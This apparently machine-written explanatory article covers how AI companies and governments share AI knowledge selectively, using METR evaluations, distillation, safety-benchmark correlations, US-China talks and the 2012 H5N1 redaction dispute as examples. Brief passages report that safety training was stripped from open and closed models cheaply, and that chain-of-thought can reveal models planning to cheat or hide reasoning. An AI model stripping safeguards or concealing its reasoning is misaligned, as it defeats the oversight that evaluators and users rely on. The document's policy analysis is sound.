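# Sharing AI knowledge with some parties while withholding it from others

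## What AI knowledge consists of and what a restriction must achieve

Selective sharing of AI knowledge means giving technical knowledge about artificial intelligence to chosen recipients while withholding it, or its riskier part, from others. AI companies do this when they let outside testers examine a model under a confidentiality agreement, and governments do it when they license a technology to allies and ban its export to rivals. Most of what they withhold is capability-relevant knowledge, meaning technical knowledge that helps its holder build or run a more capable AI system.

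Suppose a company finds a training method that achieves the same performance with half the computing power. Two outside partners, a testing organisation and a government institute, check the company's models for dangerous abilities. They need to run the new model and know a few things about how the company trained it, such as whether the training rewarded the model for concealing its reasoning. They don't need the instructions for reproducing the method, which are almost all a rival wants.

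METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was in roughly the partners' position when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI let METR use the model over a network, showed it the model's unedited reasoning, and supplied a setup guide and answers to a risk questionnaire. METR's list of what it received does not include the model file or the training method. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post reporting the results.

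### The forms AI knowledge takes

The method in the example would exist in several forms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a training recipe that exists in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads. A thief can copy the code, take the document or get a developer to talk. The table lists the forms roughly from easiest to hardest to copy, because much depends on how well the owner guards each one.

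| Form | Who can use it | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Anyone who can follow the paper | Computing power, data and engineers to build a working system |
| Unpublished training methods | Developers that already train models | The same, plus experiments to make the method work on their own systems |
| Code and data recipes | Developers with comparable machines and software | Computing power, the underlying data, staff who can adapt the code |
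| Model weights | Anyone with the file | Chips to run the model, and modest skill to alter it |
| Model answers | Any customer, for ordinary use; a developer, for training | A model of their own to train, and answers in quantity |
| Tacit knowledge | People who have worked beside skilled staff | Time, practice and a laboratory to practise in |

Ideas are easy to copy because they are small. According to specialists at RAND's workshop, the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. But a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot protect itself by guarding a few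 large files.

A data recipe describes how developers choose, clean and mix the material a model learns from. Owners keep it from outside evaluators as well as competitors. The 2025 paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* attributes this to the cost of assembling datasets, especially those that record human feedback, and to the advantage a company loses by sharing data that nobody else has.

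Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model immediately, without doing any research. A method is less immediately useful, but its holder can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer that obtained this technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Someone without chips, data and engineers could have done little with the technique except sell it to a developer that had them.

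Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and contact with skilled colleagues, and find hard to write down. An engineer who has watched many training runs may recognise that one is about to fail without being able to explain how they know. Tacit knowledge is therefore slow to copy, but people take it with them when they change jobs. The policy researcher Miles Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them.

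### Open weights, API access and distillation

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, "open source" also requires the release of other essential components, such as code and training data, though specialists disagree over which ones. API access lets a customer use a model over a network without receiving its weights. The customer sends text to the company's servers, which run the model and send back the answer.

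*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a company that keeps a model's weights can update its safety filters, watch how people use the model, revoke access or shut the system down. Once a company publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies. Users can also remove a published model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, for less than $200 of computing. API access makes such tampering harder but does not rule it out, since another team removed a closed model's protections through its owner's customisation service.

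Even a company that keeps its weights private gives away knowledge with every answer its model produces, because others can use those answers to train their own models. In this process, called distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger "teacher" model, records the replies and trains a "student" model to imitate them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps developers catch up, but it cannot directly push the best models further because it needs a teacher that already exists. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes research on careers and global problems, reports that Chinese developers use it on an enormous scale.

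The most useful outputs for training a student model include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. A student trained on this text learns the teacher's steps as well as its conclusions. Safety testers also want the text, because it can show a model planning to cheat or to hide something. A company like the one in the opening example therefore has reason to show the raw reasoning to its partners and keep it from the general public, even though both groups use the same model.

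### What a method is worth without computing power

If rivals could do nothing with a secret method, or could do just as well without it, withholding it would be pointless. Researchers disagree about how far this is so. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected test scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

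$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and $c$ is the computing power used to train it. $\delta_t$ captures progress that all developers shared in a given period, $\nu_j$ captures the lasting advantage of a particular developer, and $\varepsilon$ captures factors specific to one model. Proprietary methods are reflected mainly in $\nu_j$.

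At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance, but among smaller models, some developers got results with up to 61 times less computing power than others. The frontier estimate probably understates secret methods somewhat, because $\nu_j$ is a fixed average for each developer, and an innovation that one company introduced halfway through the period ends up in $\varepsilon$. The data also stop in March 2025. Still, Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reaches a similar view from different evidence. Its author doubts that secret methods give AI companies much of an advantage, since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite less computing power and worse data.

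Withholding a training method affects some rivals more than others. A competitor with as many chips as the company in the example can make up for a missing method by using more compute. Efficiency methods are worth most to competitors that lack the chips to do this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute last year than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with so much less compute find it harder to run experiments, train larger models and serve many users, and they depend on using what they have more efficiently. But they also lack the resources to exploit every method they learn of. A restriction on training methods therefore most hinders a rival with skilled staff and a fair number of chips, but fewer than the leader.

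### Restricting by recipient and by content

A company can restrict knowledge by recipient, for example by giving a complete training recipe to only one trusted laboratory. It can also restrict knowledge by content, for example by publishing a paper that leaves the recipe out.

Most real schemes restrict both who receives the knowledge and what they receive. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, OpenAI chose METR as the recipient and also limited what it shared. It gave METR summarised assertions about the training, including that OpenAI had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Such a statement may be the only fact about the training that matters for a risk assessment, and it would give a competitor almost no help in building the model. However, the evaluator must largely take the company's word for it.

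A larger exercise in early 2026 applied the two restrictions in sequence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public details could appear in the public version. The public therefore received less information than METR, and each company saw what the others had disclosed privately only if it was approved for publication.

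The recipient then has to keep what it has received confidential. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which limits who on its own staff knows what. Such a partner decides which of its staff to tell, much as the company decided which outside parties to tell.

### Who wants restrictions and who opposes them

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their methods from competitors. Writers on national security fear theft by a rival state. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that American investment in AI would be worthless if China could steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets. Some safety researchers want restrictions because an efficient method lets malicious actors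 train powerful models with fewer resources. For this reason, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments and developers may need to limit the publication of high-risk methods. It considers the security of these methods more neglected than the security of weights.

NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, take the other side and favour open weights. In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency argued that open weights let developers build on earlier work and bring AI tools to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals (NTIA, 2024). It recommended monitoring the risks rather than mandating restrictions. Most leading Chinese developers also publish the weights of their best models, which has won them users abroad, though 80,000 Hours notes that it earns them little money. Independent researchers object to secrecy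 because they cannot study what is withheld from them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, releasing weights in tiers according to each model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its use.

### Useful lead time at an acceptable cost

A restriction succeeds if it gives useful lead time over the excluded party without unacceptable harm to those who should benefit from the knowledge. No one in this dispute needs the secrecy to be permanent. Lead time is how long the excluded party stays behind the party that holds the knowledge. It can end when the knowledge leaks or through rediscovery, when the excluded party reaches the same result by its own work. A better method may also make the secret worthless before either happens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some innovations to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

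A restriction should be judged by how much time it adds to a rival's lag. If a rival trails by nine months with the restriction and would have trailed by six without it, the restriction added three months, and the other six come from chips, money or talent.

The company's method in the opening example halves the computing power needed for a given result. According to an estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ordinary progress in methods halved that requirement for language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival with a fixed stock of chips would therefore need about eight months to make up for the missing method. A rival that also increased its training compute about fivefold a year, as leading developers have, would need only about three months. Both figures depend on the method not leaking and on methods continuing to improve at the 2012–2023 rate. Laboratories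 published much of their work in those years. If every leading company withheld its methods, rivals would progress more slowly and each secret would last longer.

The value of such a lead depends on how the holder uses it. Three months may be enough for a developer to test a model thoroughly, or to repair software that the model could attack, without being overtaken by a less careful rival. In a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put America's lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". But a lead does little for safety if the holder uses it only to get further ahead.

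Some of the burdens of selective sharing fall on the partners it is meant to serve. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the company would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Brundage notes that dividing up information inside a company leaves fewer people looking at each research problem and may slow the work. Protection against the most capable states would burden researchers far more. At the highest of the five security levels in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework, they would work only in isolated facilities, accept limits on their travel and perhaps live on site.

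## Telling safety knowledge from knowledge that raises capability

A company that wants to help its partners without helping its rivals has to go through what it knows item by item. The word "safety" won't do the sorting, because developers apply it to work that also makes models better at everything else. Three questions are more useful:

- Does applying the knowledge improve a model's general performance?
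- Would the excluded party soon find it anyway?
- Can the intended recipient act on it?

Knowledge is easiest to share when it doesn't raise a model's general performance and the recipient can use it. If it does raise performance, its owner has a reason to withhold it, but the reason is weak if a rival will reach the same result within weeks.

### Rediscovery and the ability to act

The questions on rediscovery and on the ability to act draw on Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examines when publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people trying to stop them. In February 2019 OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied that openness improves security, as it often does with software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe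 doubted that this lesson from software applied to AI. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks, but there is no similar fix for AI misuse that exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the ways an attacker could have obtained the knowledge without the publication. The attacker might work it out alone, get it from other attackers, or read it when a different research group publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave other groups' publications out of the decision. They argue that researchers should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise each group can justify publishing by saying that another group will. This advice suits a government that can bind all its developers, but a company acting alone will find it harder to follow. If a competitor publishes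 the method next month, the company's secrecy will have delayed attackers by only a month.

Repeating a result is also much easier than having the idea. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and released it to show that a malicious actor could do the same, but OpenAI had already published its account of how the model worked. Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that many people can recreate a model from a paper, but that very few outside the research community could have had the original insight.

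Shevlane and Dafoe call the ability to act on published research "absorption and application capacity". It depends on whether people read and understand the research, and on what else they need before they can use it. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". They apply the same reasoning to defenders. It also holds for a chosen recipient, because sharing knowledge with a partner that can't use it exposes the owner to the risk of a leak without any benefit.

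Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse, not how the spread of a technology affects the balance between states. The effect on general performance therefore needs a separate test.

### Capability externalities

A capability externality is a gain in a system's general performance that comes as a side effect of safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. A developer shows raters two answers to the same request, $A$ and $B$, and asks which is better. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score $r$ that predicts the raters' choices:

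$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores.

Raters may mark an answer down for being rude or dangerous, or for being wrong, incomplete or badly written. The reward model combines these preferences into a single number, so training pushes the language model towards both harmlessness and competence. A company that gave a rival a better version of this technique, hoping to make the rival's models safer, would also improve the rival's product.

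Some critics conclude that research on human preferences amounts to capability research. Its defenders answer that making a system easier to direct is different from making it more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) distrusted verbal arguments on both sides and measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability.

They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, covering such things as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They arranged the scores in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the direction along which the models differed most, the first principal component $PC_1$. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction:

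$$\text{Capabilities score}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

This capabilities score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the chat models. For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower on safety. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation near that level looks much like another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low.

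| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising very capable models | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
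| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The pattern suggests a difference between what a model knows and how it tends to behave. More capable models were better at recognising right and wrong, but also more inclined to flatter the user. Ren and colleagues are cautious about this distinction because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability. They recommend that designers of every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

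The percentages come from comparing different models, all from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama-3 70B. They don't measure what one method does to a single model. For example, the Brier score compares the probabilities a model assigns with what turns out to be true. It had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across chat models, but it may still isolate calibration when a researcher tries two techniques on the same model. So a developer that wants to know whether its safety method has a capability externality should apply the method to one copy of a model, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two on general tests. A higher TruthfulQA score alone can't settle the question, because ordinary capability gains also raise that score.

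### Four areas of cooperation with a rival

Even a method that doesn't affect general performance can be dangerous to share. Knowing how a system detects machine-written text, for example, helps people evade it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) groups the further dangers of sharing with a rival state into four types. Joint safety research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, which troubles a state that wanted to be the only one to gain. It could improve the rival's capabilities relative to the leader's. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. And it could let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

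Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks in four areas of work. Verification mechanisms are procedures for checking claims about an AI system or its hardware. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are methods for measuring what a system can do and how safe it is.

| Area | Advances capability everywhere | Advances the rival relative to the leader | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
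|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The grades are based on reasoning about examples, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area. The reasoning is more useful than the grades because readers can apply it to particular items.

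Verification does little to raise capability because it mostly confirms what one party has already claimed. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not improve the model. The parties can also agree beforehand on what an inspector may learn, as the members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they allowed surveillance flights over their territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre may still notice how its owner protects the building, and a partner who helps write the verification software could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

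Cooperating on protocols carries even less risk, because they contain only what all parties already know and neither side needs access to the other's systems. States and companies sometimes bend international standards to their own advantage, but Bucknall and colleagues regard this as a minor risk.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A cluster of chips bought for safety experiments can train a dangerous model just as well, although partners who share the cluster are more likely to notice.

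Evaluations can involve both kinds of knowledge. Measuring a model does not improve it, but good testers try to get the best performance out of it, and their techniques are useful to anyone. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have built the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks or at making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons also draw on specialist knowledge that governments keep secret.

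Much other work on evaluation carries little of this risk. Rivals could study whether models produce false or biased content, or how test questions that slip into training data inflate scores. They could share general-purpose testing software, such as the UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect, or compare ways of judging the systems that monitor a model. Bucknall and colleagues say that their ranking is no reason to avoid cooperating on evaluations.

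### Four items put to the tests

**A procedure for reporting incidents** sets out who must notify whom, about what, and how quickly. It does not improve a model's performance. Either side could draft one alone, but a common procedure exists only if both adopt it, so it doesn't matter whether the other side could come up with it independently. The difficulty is whether the recipient can act on it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains that Washington and Beijing would each need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other. The two governments should share the procedure but check each report separately before sending it, because a reader could use a full account of how an AI agent broke into a network to repeat the attack.

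Suppose specialists write questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Reading them would not help a developer improve its models in general, so sharing them adds little to capability. But the three questions at the start of this section miss the main danger, which is that the test questions contain knowledge about weapons. A criminal group probably could not write similar questions, even though a state with its own weapons experts could, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a disclosure only by its effect on the most capable adversary. The recipient also needs experts who can mark the answers. In most cases the owner should keep the questions and share the results. It could also let a partner run the test inside a secure computing environment that hides the questions. Bucknall and colleagues say early trials have shown that this is possible. Secrecy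 also keeps the test useful, because a leaked test stops working once developers train on it.

Researchers use **methods for interpreting a model's internals** to work out what the numbers inside it represent, for instance to check whether the model is concealing something. A method that shows developers why their model fails at arithmetic may help them fix it, while one that only confirms a suspected property resembles verification. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, which could reveal properties that its developers had not known about. They do not grade interpretability itself. How soon a rival would find the method depends largely on how much related work is already public. The recipient usually needs the model's weights to use the method, so a tester who only has API access could do little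 with it. The owner should run the two-copy comparison before deciding whether to share, and should first consider partners who hold weights of their own.

The compute-saving training method from the opening example plainly raises capability. The company should withhold it, because a rival might need months to make up for not having it and the company's two partners can do their work without it.

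The company might consider publishing a cut-down version, but if it explained its idea and left out the code, it would be withholding the part that its strongest rival needs least. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the parts of a publication help different people. The scientific insight helps strong developers who had nearly reached it themselves the most. Code is more useful to weaker developers, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

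### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Earlier talks, held in Switzerland in 2024, had gone badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both governments became more interested in talks in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can break into computer systems.

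In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promised to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions testing. That part of the plan came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

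Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's foreign ministry said more generally that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. As of early December 2026, there was no known public report that the two countries had exchanged testing practices, although officials could have exchanged material without announcing it.

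In Bucknall and colleagues' scheme, testing before release falls mainly under evaluations, which makes it harder to share than an incident procedure. But "best practices" is a loose phrase that can also cover protocols. The two governments could, with little risk, agree on a protocol under which developers test for certain dangers before release, give testers enough time, and record the results in a common format. The test questions and the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are evaluations in the strict sense. Cyberattack, the danger that brought the two governments together, is among the subjects on which test content is most sensitive. A sensible exchange would therefore start with the protocol and withhold the test content.

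Each government has a reason to want the other's developers to test more carefully. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, one of Bucknall's co-authors, told ThePrint that the Chinese side worries that the United States may not regulate its most advanced models enough. The four-by-four table leaves out the benefit each country would get from more careful testing in the other.

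It is less certain whether either side could act on what it received. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the 2024 meeting as a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Diplomats can pass on a protocol but can't judge whether a testing method is sound. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public still didn't know who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

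Some of the American practice is unfinished. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. These audits have not taken place yet, so American officials have few lessons from them to share.

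### Whether anything safe to share is also new

A sceptic could object that this leaves nothing worth exchanging. Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols safe largely because they record what everyone already knows, and sharing what both sides already know is harmless but seems pointless.

The objection is sound when the owner's only reason for sharing is that the rival would soon find the item anyway, because sharing then saves the rival a few weeks' work and changes little else. But an item can also be safe to share because it doesn't raise capability, regardless of who already has it. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It could explain these locks without revealing weapons secrets.

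A rival may also be capable of discovering something but never have looked for it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to search for better training methods, and weaker ones to search for better ways of catching a model that cheats on its tests. Developers within a country also differ in skill. A leading Chinese laboratory may have little to learn from an American guide to testing, while a smaller one could apply the guide but not write it, which puts the smaller laboratory in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

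Parties also gain from following the same protocol. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental, AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments know how to send a warning, but unless they have agreed on when to send one, the country with the hospital can't tell whether the other side is silent because it is unaware, is still investigating, or attacked on purpose. A warning would also give the government that receives it new information.

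The sceptic has the better case on dangerous-capability tests. An American test of a model's skill at cyberattacks would help Chinese testers mainly by showing them questions and techniques they had not thought of, and the United States has most reason to keep those secret.

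## Redacting research for selected readers: the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011, the US government attempted a compromise between openness and secrecy for two papers on bird flu. It wanted scientific journals to print the conclusions without the methods, and vetted researchers to receive the full text. Six months later, both papers had appeared in full.

### Two manuscripts and a request to cut them

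H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. In 2011 two research groups reported laboratory versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one group, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Health officials needed to know that it could, but the details might also help someone make a dangerous virus.

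Fouchier announced his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. Enemark (2017) recounts in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that the editors of *Science* sent Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which sought advice in October from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board is an independent expert committee that advises American government departments.

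The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December NIH announced that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had voted unanimously, and its members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The recommendation was not binding on the scientists or the editors. NIH added that the government was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the missing details. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the redacted papers were due to appear in March 2012.

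CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Fouchier's group sent *Science* a shortened version despite disagreeing with the request. The editors had reservations too. Philip Campbell of *Nature* said that flu researchers must have the full details. Bruce Alberts of *Science* later explained that his journal would publish in full by default, because no system existed for getting the details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The redaction therefore depended on an access system that was still only a plan in December.

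### The Geneva meeting and the second vote

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They included Fouchier and Kawaoka, as well as a member of the American board and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. The group read both the full and the redacted manuscripts under tight security.

The participants agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, because health agencies needed the findings urgently and nobody could set up restricted access in time. Some also doubted that the cuts would conceal much. The research methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. The group preferred full publication, but only after a public explanation of the studies and a review of laboratory safety. In the meantime, the researchers would extend the pause they had begun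 in January on this line of work.

The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. It considered revised manuscripts, new unpublished data on the virus in the wild, clarifications from the two scientists and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

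The board's test favours unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term danger, or the possible harm is too great for any benefit to justify. The majority thought that the revised papers did not immediately enable misuse and might improve the monitoring of outbreaks. It also worried that other countries might see the United States as hiding useful health information and become less willing to cooperate.

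The six dissenters had the same full text and secret briefing as the other twelve specialists, but concluded that Fouchier's findings were "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that health agencies could use the findings soon, since existing monitoring could not spot a new, highly transmissible strain before it spread. Both sides based their votes on who could act on the knowledge and how quickly, which Shevlane and Dafoe later called absorption and application capacity.

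Even the majority kept one restriction on content, advising against adding any information that would let a reader make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### Why no system for restricted access existed

The Geneva participants listed what such a system would have to settle, including who would qualify as a reader and which organisation would decide. NIH had paid for the research, but many of the laboratories that wanted the details were abroad. An American agency choosing among them would also have been choosing among the countries that supplied the virus. Under a WHO agreement that took effect in May 2011, countries provide flu samples and expect a share of the benefits from research on them. A government that had provided samples would have had good reason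 to stop if its scientists were denied the details.

The number of readers was hard to limit. Laboratories that track outbreaks and groups developing vaccines wanted the findings. *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011) quotes the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem. A list of established flu researchers would leave those scientists out, and nobody could add them in advance.

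It was also unclear what law would bind the people on the list. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that the funding terms required the Rotterdam laboratory to follow NIH policies and the relevant American regulations. A scientist in another country who only received the text would have signed no such terms. Classifying the methods as secret would have created a legal duty, but it would have shut out most of the foreign readers the plan was meant to serve. Redaction could even have made lawful sharing harder, because American export rules exempt most published research and the removed passages would not have been published.

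The details were also becoming harder to keep secret. Fouchier had spoken about his work in Malta before the board saw his manuscript. He later stopped discussing the disputed details, but by then editors, advisers and officials had seen full drafts. The meeting's report gives no estimate of how long a redaction would have kept the details secret. Since specialists could infer much of the missing material, redaction would probably have delayed a skilled laboratory less than an amateur. David Franz, a board member, had said in December that he wanted to keep the details from amateurs and terrorists.

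The Geneva meeting was a small, successful case of selective sharing. Its participants could read the manuscripts in a guarded room because they only had to judge them. This arrangement would have worked much less well for a laboratory comparing the findings with new samples, where several staff would have needed to consult the text for months.

Enemark proposes a "targeted export" permit to fill the gap. A scientist would submit a list of recipients, and the government would license the scientist to send the complete findings only to them. A journal could vouch for the quality of the work in a letter, and the government would pay the direct costs of the transfer. The scientist would still lose much of the career benefit of publication.

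Enemark's scheme would also send the findings to the diplomatic representatives of every state in the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. This is because a government that hides a dangerous method from other governments may be suspected of building a weapon. But well over a hundred governments would then have the text. The permit might keep a method from terrorists for a while, but it could not keep one from rival states, and many restrictions on AI knowledge are aimed at rival states.

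### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had the legal power that the American board lacked, but only through export law. According to slides published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available. European Union rules control the export of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. H5N1 was on the control list, and the rules count emailing technical information abroad as an export.

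On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that detailed information about the virus could not leave the EU without a permit, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. Enemark says this was the first time scientists in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to a foreign journal. The maximum penalty for submitting without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest. A letter to parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), announced on 27 April that the government had granted the permit, taking into account the American board's favourable advice.

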